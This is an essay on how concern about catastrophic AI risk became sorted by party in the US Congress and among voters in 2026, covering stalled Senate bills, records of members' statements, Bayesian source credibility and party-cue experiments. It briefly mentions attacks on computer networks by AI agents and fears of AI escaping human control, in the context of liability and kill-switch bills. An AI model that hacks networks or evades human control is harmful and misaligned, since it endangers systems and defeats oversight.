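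Former President Barack Obama privately urged Democrats to make AI a top priority, and Jeffries called a meeting of House Democrats for September 15 to discuss what to do. Neither gave members a definite position on a pause. By mid-September, calling for action on AI had become a recognisably Democratic message, but calling for a stop to its development had not.

### The Thune–Klobuchar talks

The federal bill with the best prospects was bipartisan. Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was also involved. Gold (2026) reported on September 10 in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it the following week.

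According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators were considering a "duty of care". Developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were doing so. California's SB 1047 had used a similar standard. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

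OpenAI was the bill's strongest supporter among the laboratories. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups thought the bill risked letting the industry police itself, as Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch law, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

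By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bill before the election. The dates don't support blaming the "hoax" posts. On September 11, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had already described the dispute over how far the bill should go. The day after the posts, Thune told reporters that he was still working with Klobuchar and thought their bill was the "right approach".

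Trump may still have made a deal harder, since he could veto it. But John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he expected no vote because there was no agreed solution, little time and other priorities. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week. The party's Senate leaders seem to have treated the matter as difficult and not very urgent, rather than as a hoax.

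### The other federal bills

Hawley and Blumenthal had already written a bill on federal testing, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which went to the Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. Under it, the Energy Department would evaluate every model above a set level of computing power before release. Developers could not opt out, and those that broke the rules would face heavy daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

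Almost a year later, the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that recent attacks by AI agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger to computer networks. Their bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

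Hawley then found a second Democratic partner, Chris Murphy of Connecticut. Their bill would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking by those agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

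After the election, a new group of bills appeared. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Testing and reporting of catastrophic risks | Talks stalled in September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Federal evaluation before release | In committee since September 2025 |
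| Lieu–Moran | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | A "kill switch" that a person can operate | Sponsors seeking support in September |
| Hawley–Murphy | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by October 1 |
| SAFE AI Act | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft in December |
| MONITOR Act | 1 Democrat | A licence before release | New in December |
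| FRONTIER Act, revised | 1 Democrat | Independent evaluation, no binding safety standards | New version by December |

Hashim and colleagues regard the last three as the serious frontier AI bills now available. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, a milder measure than the pause Sanders wants. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

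The FRONTIER Act is the most informative about sorting because it has existed in two versions. Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte wrote the first, a June draft that would have suspended state laws. The new version doesn't override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on, though Trahan says they are still talking. Preemption was a large part of what the original bill offered Republicans who favour fast development, so Trahan probably lost a partner when it was removed.

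Democrats also needed Republicans less by December. In September, any bill needed Republican leaders' consent to reach a vote. By December, Democrats had won control of Congress starting in January and could introduce bills to set out their own position. The smaller number of Republican sponsors may reflect this shift in bargaining power more than a change in anyone's opinion of the risk.

Some Republicans continued to join voluntarily. In November, 26 House members founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus whose stated concerns include loss of control. Seven of them (27%) were Republicans, though Republicans held about half the seats in the House. The founders wanted a bipartisan group and presumably tried to recruit Republicans, so the actual gap in interest between the parties may be larger.

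### What members of Congress had said by January 2026

Congress has never held a roll-call vote on a bill mainly about catastrophic AI risk, so nobody can measure sorting there as precisely as in California's votes on SB 1047. The best substitutes are two records of what members have said in public. Two writers on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, each compiled one, using language models to do most of the reading.

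For Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), Anthropic's model Claude searched for every member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member from 0 to 100 on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, how much they worried about a risk to all humanity, and how far competition with China drove their position. Roe compared the scores with a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

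Claude found no substantial statement on AI by 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Among the others, ideology didn't predict who took AGI seriously. Scores for worry about humanity also seemed mostly unrelated to ideology, except that most of the highest scorers were Democrats.

Roe also describes 21 members who took AGI seriously. The following count by party is based on those descriptions and includes Sanders among the Democrats.

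| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Takes AGI seriously | 11 | 10 |
| Of these, concerned about safety | 9 | 2 |
| Partly or possibly concerned | 1 | 2 |
| Not clearly concerned, mostly focused on China | 1 | 6 |

Almost as many Republicans as Democrats expected AI to become very powerful, but the two groups drew different conclusions. Ten of the eleven Democrats were at least partly concerned about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans. Six Republicans mainly feared that China would develop it first. These 21 members were a vocal minority, so the table is weak evidence about the parties as a whole, and a single new speech could move a member to a different row.

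Roe checked many of the quotations and found very few errors, including a minor one. Some of the scores were also checked and were reasonable but noisy. The larger weakness is that public statements differ from private beliefs and from votes, as a reader who works in policy pointed out in the comments.

Even so, the January record shows that Democrats were already over-represented among the most worried members eight months before Trump called the danger a hoax. That timing matters for testing whether his cue divided the parties.

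### The November record and its party balance

By November many more members had spoken. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, gives each member of the next Congress a letter grade and counts those with an A or B as taking catastrophic risk seriously. Forty-two senators (42%) and 120 House members (28%) qualified. Van Hollen received an A and Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer a B.

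Claude assigned the first grades. Amram then checked almost all the senators' grades by hand and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate total is more reliable. Part of the difference between the chambers may come from these checks, or from senators making more public statements, rather than from a difference in concern.

The totals limit how far the parties could have sorted, though they don't show the actual extent. Democrats will need at least 51 senators to control the Senate, because a Republican vice president breaks ties, and at least 218 representatives to control the House. Even if every member with an A or B were a Democrat, at least nine Democratic senators and 98 Democratic representatives would have lower grades. So taking the risk seriously in public was not yet nearly universal among Democrats, particularly in the House.

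The qualifying members almost certainly include some Republicans. Hawley and Kennedy are still in the Senate, and both have spoken of AI escaping human control or threatening humanity. But the membership of the new caucus, the first responses to Coxon, and Roe's list all suggest that most are Democrats. There is very probably a party gap, but measuring it reliably would require counting the members by party, using grades that people had checked.

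The two records do not show that concern in Congress multiplied in ten months, because they are not directly comparable. Roe scored the members then in office, and Amram graded those elected for 2027. One used a numerical scale and the other letters, with different definitions. Most importantly, the September warnings gave every politician a reason to comment. Many of the 162 members may have been stating a view for the first time, which is how sorting on a new issue is likely to begin.

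### Risk, rules and the fear of losing to China

In September, as before, Republicans' beliefs about the danger were a poor predictor of the policies they wanted. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas wanted AI "to flourish" and also sponsored the kill-switch bill. Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote if Congress had a solution, but he opposed a moratorium because America would "lose our edge to China".

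China appears in both parties' arguments. Senator Elissa Slotkin was the only Democrat on Roe's list who mainly feared losing the race. Roe also found that most members had China in mind when they talked about AI, but the most conservative were more likely to mention only China. Trump appealed to the same fear in September when he wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

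Even a senator who fears a catastrophe can use this argument against a pause. If a slowdown let a less cautious Chinese developer take the lead, the chance of AI escaping human control might stay the same or rise. Altman replied that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, and he asked for international coordination, which would weaken the argument if China agreed to it.

Sponsorship suggests that the parties differed most clearly on strict federal rules without preemption, where Maloy of Utah was the only Republican among the five lead sponsors of the December bills. They differed less on testing, where Hawley and Thune both had Democratic partners. Their beliefs about the risk overlapped enough that Republican senators contradicted their own president. One would have expected this order from the early state laws.

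### Voters

Voters had begun to sort as well, though less than politicians. In YouGov's polling, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed near 45%.

Liberals became more worried, while conservatives' level of worry did not change as Republican leaders attacked AI regulation. The trend therefore gives no sign that those leaders made their voters less worried. Their cues could still have kept conservatives from growing more worried, but the trend can't show what conservatives would have thought without them.

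The gap is also modest, and ideology had become only slightly useful for predicting concern about extinction. In a group split equally between liberals and conservatives, with the 2026 percentages, guessing that everyone was concerned would be right 53% of the time. Guessing that liberals were concerned and conservatives were not would be right 58% of the time.

This comparison is also by ideology rather than party. Most liberals vote for Democrats and most conservatives for Republicans, but the comparison leaves out moderates, who belong to both parties. The gap between all Democrats and all Republicans could therefore be smaller or larger than 16 points.

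None of the three-year change can safely be attributed to the "hoax" posts, because they came near the end of the period and only polls that finished interviewing after September 14 could have recorded a response to them. Even a change between early and late September would be ambiguous, because Coxon's warning, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all came within a week. To separate their effects, a pollster would have had to ask the same question on September 7, 13 and 20, or show Trump's statement to a random half of the respondents.

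By the midterms, voters had not come to trust one party over the other on AI, so in Petrocik's terms neither party owned the issue. The new House caucus cited polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. In a Transformer poll published in December, voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown in AI. In the same series, Moran and Trahan each urged their own party to offer safeguards before the 2028 election.

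## Why a source's label changes the weight of its evidence

Every member of Congress could read the same warnings from Anthropic's staff in September 2026, but most of the members who called for action were Democrats. Labels such as "Republican", "effective altruist" and "doomer" could produce a difference like this in two ways. People may resist a conclusion because accepting it would set them against their own group, which is called identity-protective reasoning. They may also discount a claim because they think its source is biased. This is source-credibility reasoning, and it can be rational.

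Suppose a researcher tells a Republican senator that AI may escape human control. The senator may look for flaws in his argument because agreeing with him would make her seem disloyal. Or she may know that a movement worried about extinction pays his salary, and conclude that he would say the same thing whatever the evidence. She dismisses the warning in both cases, and she may not know which reason led her to do so.

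### The cost of disagreeing with one's group

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain identity-protective reasoning by the personal consequences of holding an opinion. Being wrong about climate change does an ordinary citizen almost no harm, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. But if friends and colleagues treat an opinion as a sign of loyalty, a citizen who disagrees with them can lose their trust, and sometimes work. It then makes sense for each person to believe what the group believes, even though society suffers when everyone does so.

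Kahan and colleagues think people seldom feel pressure to match their group's view on a factual question. The pressure begins only when the answer becomes a sign of membership. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, because no group treats the answer that way.

Legislators don't fit the theory neatly. A senator's opinion can change the law, so she has more reason than a voter to get the facts right. She also has more to lose by offending her party, which chooses her committee posts and can deny her renomination. It is also unclear whether views on AI risk had become a sign of party loyalty by late 2026, since some Republicans openly contradicted Trump's "hoax" statements.

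### How two legislators can draw different conclusions from one warning

Source-credibility reasoning can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

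Two hypothetical legislators both put the chance that AI poses a catastrophic danger at 10%. A research group then publishes a warning. Both think the group would have had a 60% chance of issuing one if the danger were real. The legislator who trusts the group puts the chance of a warning at only 10% if the danger were not real, a ratio of 6. The sceptical legislator thinks the group exists to raise alarms and puts that chance at 50%, a ratio of 1.2.

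The trusting legislator's odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40%, and the sceptic's rise to 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. If two unrelated groups then issue similar warnings, she multiplies her odds by 6 twice more and reaches 96%, while he multiplies his by 1.2 twice more and reaches about 16%. They are now 80 percentage points apart, though they started with the same estimate, heard the same evidence and applied the same rule.

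Three warnings seldom come from unrelated groups. In Washington, a Senate fellow, a think tank and a campaign group might all depend on effective altruist funding. Suppose the think tank and the campaign group each have an even chance of repeating the fellow's warning and otherwise judge for themselves. Each would then warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and, by the trusting legislator's estimate, 55% of the time if it is not. Each extra warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.45.

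| | Trusting legislator | Sceptical legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 10% | 10% |
| After one warning | 40% | 12% |
| After three independent warnings | 96% | 16% |
| After three, if the later two have an even chance of repeating the first | 59% | 13% |
| After three, if the later two always repeat the first | 40% | 12% |

A trusting legislator who overlooks the shared funding therefore ends up at 96% when she should be at 59% or lower. The sceptic has little to correct because he gave the warnings so little weight. Accounting for the shared funding narrows the gap between the two legislators from 80 points to about 45.

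Suppose the sceptic, at 12% after the first warning, hears another from a colleague in his own party who usually opposes regulation. He thinks this colleague would speak up 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The ratio is again 6, so his estimate rises to 44%. The colleague may know less about AI than the research group, but the sceptic believes he wouldn't give the warning without a good reason.

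That calculation assumes the colleague judged the matter for himself. But Mike Rogers said Dario Amodei's essay had convinced him. A Republican who hears this learns that an ally found the essay persuasive, but does not get a second technical assessment.

### When is the discount fair?

The sceptic needs a reason for his figure of 50%. Good reasons would include a group's record of false alarms or evidence that it hires only people who already believe in the danger. But if he calls the group biased merely because it warns of catastrophe, his reasoning is circular, and nobody who gives such a warning can persuade him. The label "doomer" makes this mistake easier because it describes a person's conclusion, whereas "effective altruist", when accurate, gives some information about a person's funding and associates.

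The same discount applies to reassurance. Suppose an investor in AI companies would call the technology safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. Hearing him call it safe should lower a 10% estimate that it is unsafe only to about 9.5%. A legislator who discounts warnings from effective altruists but accepts reassurance from shareholders is applying a double standard.

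Distrust alone can't make a warning count as evidence of safety. The source would have to be more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. A legislator who becomes less worried on hearing a warning is therefore probably reacting to something other than the source's bias.

### Experiments on party cues

In the classic experiment on party cues, Cohen (2003), *Party Over Policy*, gave 79 students with strong partisan views what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. One version of the plan offered nearly $800 a month to a family with one child, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The other offered $250 a month for at most a year and a half. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely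 opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| | Generous plan | Stringent plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 5.70 |
| Liberals, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, Republicans in favour | 6.13 | 4.86 |
| Conservatives, Democrats in favour | 2.38 | 3.00 |

In Cohen's study, liberal students preferred a stringent plan backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans, while conservative students preferred the generous Republican-backed plan. When Cohen gave other students the plans without any party positions, liberals preferred the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31 and conservatives preferred the stringent one by 4.71 to 3.00. The students could therefore tell the plans apart, but the parties' positions influenced them more than the plans' content did.

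Conservative students who saw party positions reported reading as carefully as those who didn't, and remembered as many details. Liberal students who knew more about welfare followed their party as closely as those who knew less. On average, the students also played down their party's influence. In the first study, they rated the influence of the plan's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and the influence of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.25.

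Cohen also found an effect he hadn't predicted: students of both ideologies rated a plan more highly when it went against its supporters' usual views. When Republicans backed the plan, the generous version averaged 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. When Democrats backed it, students preferred the stringent version, but this preference was weaker and could have been due to chance. The finding supports the idea that a Republican who warns about AI, or an effective altruist who plays down the danger, will be unusually persuasive.

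The samples were small, and Cohen chose students with strong feelings about welfare. Larger surveys have since found similar behaviour among American adults. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, made use of Donald Trump having taken both liberal and conservative positions on many of the same issues. In one question, quoted in BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they told people that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and asked whether those people supported it too. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction. So were self-described conservatives, even when he took the liberal side.

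*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (Barber and Pope, 2023) repeated the test with 978 people and 20 issues, having asked them some weeks earlier how much they cared about each issue. Being told that Trump supported a liberal policy moved Republicans who didn't care about the issue 0.32 toward supporting it, on a scale from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support). That is equivalent to 16 in every 100 switching from opposition to support. Republicans who cared very much moved 0.22, about 30% less, though the margins of error overlap.

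A conservative cue had the opposite pattern. It moved Republicans who cared very much by 0.18 in the conservative direction and had no clear effect on those who didn't care. Trump's dismissal of AI risk suited his party's dislike of regulation, so by this pattern it should have most affected Republicans who cared most about AI. But Josh Hawley, who cared a great deal, kept investigating AI's "existential risk". One senator doesn't disprove an average effect, but his case shows why results from the public may not apply to politicians with a record to defend.

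These studies mainly measured support for policies, but party positions can also change beliefs about facts. Cohen found in another study that party positions affected support for the welfare plan by changing what people assumed to be true of it and which moral values they saw in it. Following a party on the minimum wage can be sensible if its leaders share your values and have studied the subject. This is harder to justify on a factual question, such as whether AI systems can escape human control, unless the leaders have better information.

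NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports an experiment by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear policy information made people less likely to follow their party. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Many legislators first heard about AI risk as a slogan, before they saw a bill, so they may have had little to go on except party cues.

### Experiments on reading evidence

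If identity affects how people understand facts, the effect should appear even when a question has one correct answer. Kahan and colleagues tested this with 1,111 American adults. Some saw a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as a study of cities that had banned concealed handguns. They were asked whether the cream or the ban had made things better or worse. The tables were hard to read because the larger raw number suggested the wrong answer, and people had to compare proportions to find the right one. Overall, 59% got it wrong.

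Party made no real difference to how people read the skin cream results, but people read the gun results more accurately when the correct answer suited their politics. The researchers had also tested each person's numeracy, meaning skill and care with numbers. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported, rather than contradicted, their politics. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people skilled with numbers use that skill selectively, checking the data more closely when the easy answer is unwelcome.

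Later studies have mostly not supported this alarming idea, which suggests that expertise in a technical subject like AI would push the parties further apart. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues' *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, used immigration policy instead of guns.

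Kahan and a co-author had blamed such failures on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore questioned 2,355 people from a representative American panel, after one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy didn't widen the gap. On gun control, the gap was smaller among the more numerate half.

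This sample therefore showed the basic bias, at well under half the size of either gap in the original study, but did not support the claim that skill makes it worse. The bias also does not appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Differences between Democrats and Republicans were small and statistically insignificant, although the parties had fought bitterly over all four.

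The best evidence about politicians comes from Denmark. In Baekgaard and colleagues' *Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), more than 900 city councillors compared two fictitious providers of a public service. In one version, 47 of 56 parents were satisfied with one school and 107 of 139 with the other, so the first did better (84% against 77%) despite having fewer satisfied parents. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors identified the better school, and their views on privatisation made no difference.

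Once the researchers labelled the schools public and private, councillors' attitudes strongly affected their answers. Councillors had an 84% to 98% chance of answering correctly when the result agreed with their attitudes, but only a 38% to 61% chance when it contradicted them most strongly. The researchers found the effect in three of four comparisons, and it was about as large among councillors as among ordinary Danes.

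In a further experiment, councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures, all pointing the same way. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken the influence of prior attitudes, but it tended to strengthen it, though this result was less firm. The sceptic in the Bayesian example moves a little closer to the truth with each new warning, whereas these politicians became more likely to misread the figures. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* adds that politicians resist attempts to correct such bias more than the public does.

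However, the labels in the Danish study named who provided a service, not who produced the evidence. The councillors were defending an opinion about privatisation, and most legislators had no comparable opinion about AI. The study is therefore a better guide to how Hawley or David Sacks, who already have opinions about AI, will read the next report on it than to how an undecided senator will.

### Why the two kinds of reasoning are hard to tell apart

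In a 2019 review of research on climate opinion, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue that someone who wants only to be accurate will still reject evidence from sources she considers unreliable. Because people usually find sources on their own side more reliable, her behaviour looks just like that of someone protecting an identity. Most studies record only that people rejected unwelcome evidence, which fits both explanations.

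The warning from a party colleague is ambiguous in the same way. It might persuade the sceptic because he finds the colleague credible, or equally because it shows him that a loyal member of his party can say such things. Cohen's finding about unexpected endorsements also has several possible explanations. He suggested that people might trust speakers who go against their own usual bias, prefer moderates, or read surprising messages more carefully.

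Tables of fictitious numbers with one right answer help because people can work out the answer without trusting the source. But people may also check a result less carefully when it matches what they expected, whether or not they wanted it to be true. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore measured prior beliefs separately. Agreement with those beliefs raised accuracy by about 6 points, and political identity still raised it by about 8. The American public therefore seems to show something like identity-protective reasoning, but the effect is modest.

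Some legislators may have ignored warnings about AI because they doubted the source. They may be behaving reasonably until independent testing or a trusted colleague backs up the warnings, which should change their minds. Better evidence will have less effect on legislators who ignored the warnings to protect their standing in the party.

### Has anyone tested labels on claims about AI?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people the same warning about AI under a Democratic, Republican or effective altruist label. The closest experiments attach labels to something other than a warning about AI.

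- In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some people read a warning that a chatbot favoured the party they opposed. It then persuaded them less on economic policy. The label was on an AI system as the speaker, and the subject was not AI.
- For *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people judged the reasoning in arguments with different authorship labels. The labels swayed people across the political spectrum, but the researchers had deliberately chosen fairly neutral arguments.
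- Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told 4,451 Americans about deceptive uses of AI by either Democrats or Republicans, or gave them no information. Neither party became significantly less popular, even among its opponents. The label was on a party's conduct, not on a claim about risk.

These studies make it likely that a label would change how people receive a warning about AI, but they don't establish by how much. Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing legislative staff one paragraph about loss of control and attributing it at random to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator, an effective altruist group or nobody. If they first asked the staff how likely each source was to raise a false alarm, they could compare each person's response with the one Bayes' rule implies. Any resistance beyond that would be a better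 measure of identity-protective reasoning than anything now available.

### Other explanations for a legislator's position

Source labels may not be the main reason that positions on AI split by party. Legislators also differ in their donors, constituents, fear of China and views on regulation, and each of these differences could produce a party gap even if everyone trusted the same sources.

Donors are the most popular explanation for legislators' positions on AI, and one of the hardest to establish. Political committees look for candidates who already agree with them, so a match between money and votes doesn't show which came first. Rogers called for slower development even though a group that promotes AI supported his campaign, which is evidence against the donor explanation. Money may have more effect by keeping legislators from introducing bills, which leaves no record.

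Constituency interests may explain some positions that party can't, such as why Ro Khanna and Evan Low, two Silicon Valley Democrats, opposed SB 1047. But Scott Wiener wrote the bill while representing San Francisco, where several leading AI companies are based, so local industry doesn't fully explain legislators' positions either.

Beliefs about China can divide people who agree about how powerful AI will become, as they did among the members of Congress whose statements Roe collected in January 2026. Those beliefs may come partly from party leaders. If so, they are one way party cues influence positions on AI, rather than a separate explanation for those positions.

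Views on regulation probably explain more of the party divide than any other factor. In 2021, before any national leader had given them a cue about AI, the state legislators surveyed already differed by party far more over formal regulation than over AI's risks. Long-standing disagreement about the size of government explains that pattern more easily than labels do, because hardly any legislator had heard the term "doomer" by then.

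An international survey seems to contradict this. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, while left–right ideology and trust in government made no difference. If that held for American legislators, beliefs about the danger of AI would matter more than general views on regulation.

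It probably doesn't hold for them. The result combines seven countries, so it could hide an American party gap like the 16-point one among local officials in 2023. A Republican can also accept a statement as mild as "AI requires regulation" while opposing every proposed bill. And because respondents were surveyed only once, some may have called AI risky because they already wanted rules for it.

Legislators who dislike regulation also have a motive to doubt any danger that would justify it, whatever their party thinks and whoever issued the warning. Researchers could test this by describing the same risk to two groups of Republican legislators, telling one that the remedy is a new licensing agency and the other that it is a military programme to defend against rogue AI. If the first group rates the danger lower, its members were objecting to the remedy.

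## Whether sorting makes later agreement harder

A legislator who rejects an AI rule this year can support it next year if new evidence persuades her. According to the lock-in argument, sorting takes this freedom away. Once a position belongs to a party, its members have reasons not to change their minds, so the parties stay apart even if the evidence changes.

### The case for lock-in

Members of Congress who break with their party's position risk losing a primary. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, accepted that climate change was real and proposed a carbon tax. In 2010 he lost his party's nomination by 71% to 29%. He had also voted for the unpopular bank bailout of 2008, so climate was not the only reason, but colleagues who agreed with him could see the danger of saying so. When such members lose or go quiet, the party looks more united and the next dissenter takes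 a bigger risk.

Sorting also affects which experts legislators hear. The majority party chooses most witnesses at congressional hearings, and offices tend to call people they already know. If Democrats invite most of the scientists who warn of catastrophe, Republicans will rarely meet them and may wonder why the other party favors them. The scientists will then depend on Democratic offices to be heard, which will make them look even more partisan.

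Finally, when power changes hands, the new administration reverses earlier commitments, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. A company that expects a rule to last four years has little reason to reorganise its research around it, and an agency can't build up skill in testing models if every second president dismantles it.

It is still uncertain how strong these effects are for AI, and nobody yet knows whether politicians will lose nominations for dissenting on it. More than a dozen Republicans contradicted Trump's "hoax" posts in September 2026, but nearly all of that year's primaries were over, and most of those members won't face another before 2028.

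Parties also abandon positions that once seemed fixed. Republican leaders favoured free trade for decades before Trump made tariffs party policy, and most Republicans in Congress went along. Party loyalty can therefore speed up a change of position if the leader changes first.

### Counting votes in the Senate

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because 41 senators can block a final vote by keeping debate going indefinitely. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are there. Some budget measures need only a simple majority, but Senate rules keep most regulation out of them.

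Suppose the majority party has 53 senators, as Republicans did in 2025 and 2026, and 48 of them support a measure on AI. The table shows how many of the other party's 47 senators would have to join them.

| | Votes needed | From the other party | Share of its senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget measure | 51 | 3 | 6% |
| Ordinary bill | 60 | 12 | 26% |
| Treaty | 67 | 19 | 40% |

Sorting doesn't change these totals. Sixty supporters can pass a bill whether they divide 50 and 10 between the parties or 32 and 28. But sorting can block a measure if it leaves too few supporters in the second party to reach the total needed. If positions sorted completely, all 53 members of one party would vote yes and all 47 of the other would vote no, and the measure would fail both as a bill and as a treaty.

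Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Trump will remain president for two more years, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If Democrats have 51 senators and three of them oppose a bill that Trump has vetoed, the other 48 will need 19 Republicans, as they would for a treaty.

A treaty can win the support of two-thirds of the Senate even when the parties are far apart. In December 2010 the Senate approved New START, President Obama's nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it after Obama promised to spend billions more on modernising American nuclear weapons, a promise some of them cared about more than the treaty.

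### What other governments can rely on

Presidents usually avoid the two-thirds rule by signing executive agreements. Some rest on the president's own powers and others on a law Congress passed in the ordinary way. A president can also make a political promise that isn't legally binding. All of these are quicker than a treaty, but the other party has little reason to keep an agreement that never needed its votes.

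In March 2015, while Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the resulting agreement in 2018. Obama also joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

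Treaties don't fully solve the problem, because presidents have withdrawn from those too without asking the Senate. The two-thirds vote matters mostly because when 19 opposition senators vote for a treaty, foreign governments can infer that the next administration will probably tolerate it.

As a rough calculation, suppose each party has an even chance of winning each presidential election, and one party would always keep an AI agreement. If the other party would always abandon it, the agreement has a 25% chance of surviving two elections. If the other party would keep it four times in five, the chance rises to 81%.

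This would matter a great deal in an agreement to slow AI development. China would give up progress immediately in exchange for many years of American restraint, and at 25% it would be sensible to refuse or to cheat. Chinese policy can change abruptly as well, so American sorting isn't the only reason for distrust. There is also little public pressure for international rules in either country. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation of AI, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

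### Climate change, the warning case

Egan and Mullin (2023) report in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Republicans and Democrats showed similar concern about climate change thirty years ago. As a candidate in 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect, and as president he signed the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. By 2021, House votes on climate bills divided almost perfectly by party.

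Shared concern about climate change had not been enough to produce a strong treaty. In 1997 senators voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, a group that included China. Both parties would probably also reject an AI treaty that didn't bind China. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, too, would consider a pause only if it were verifiable, "truly global" and included China.

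Researchers disagree about how the parties separated on climate change. Egan and Mullin emphasise Republican voters' dependence on carbon-heavy industries and the long campaign against regulation by those industries and conservative groups. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that cues from Democrats mattered more, because Republican voters who heard Democratic leaders discuss the climate in the news reacted against the messengers and became more sceptical.

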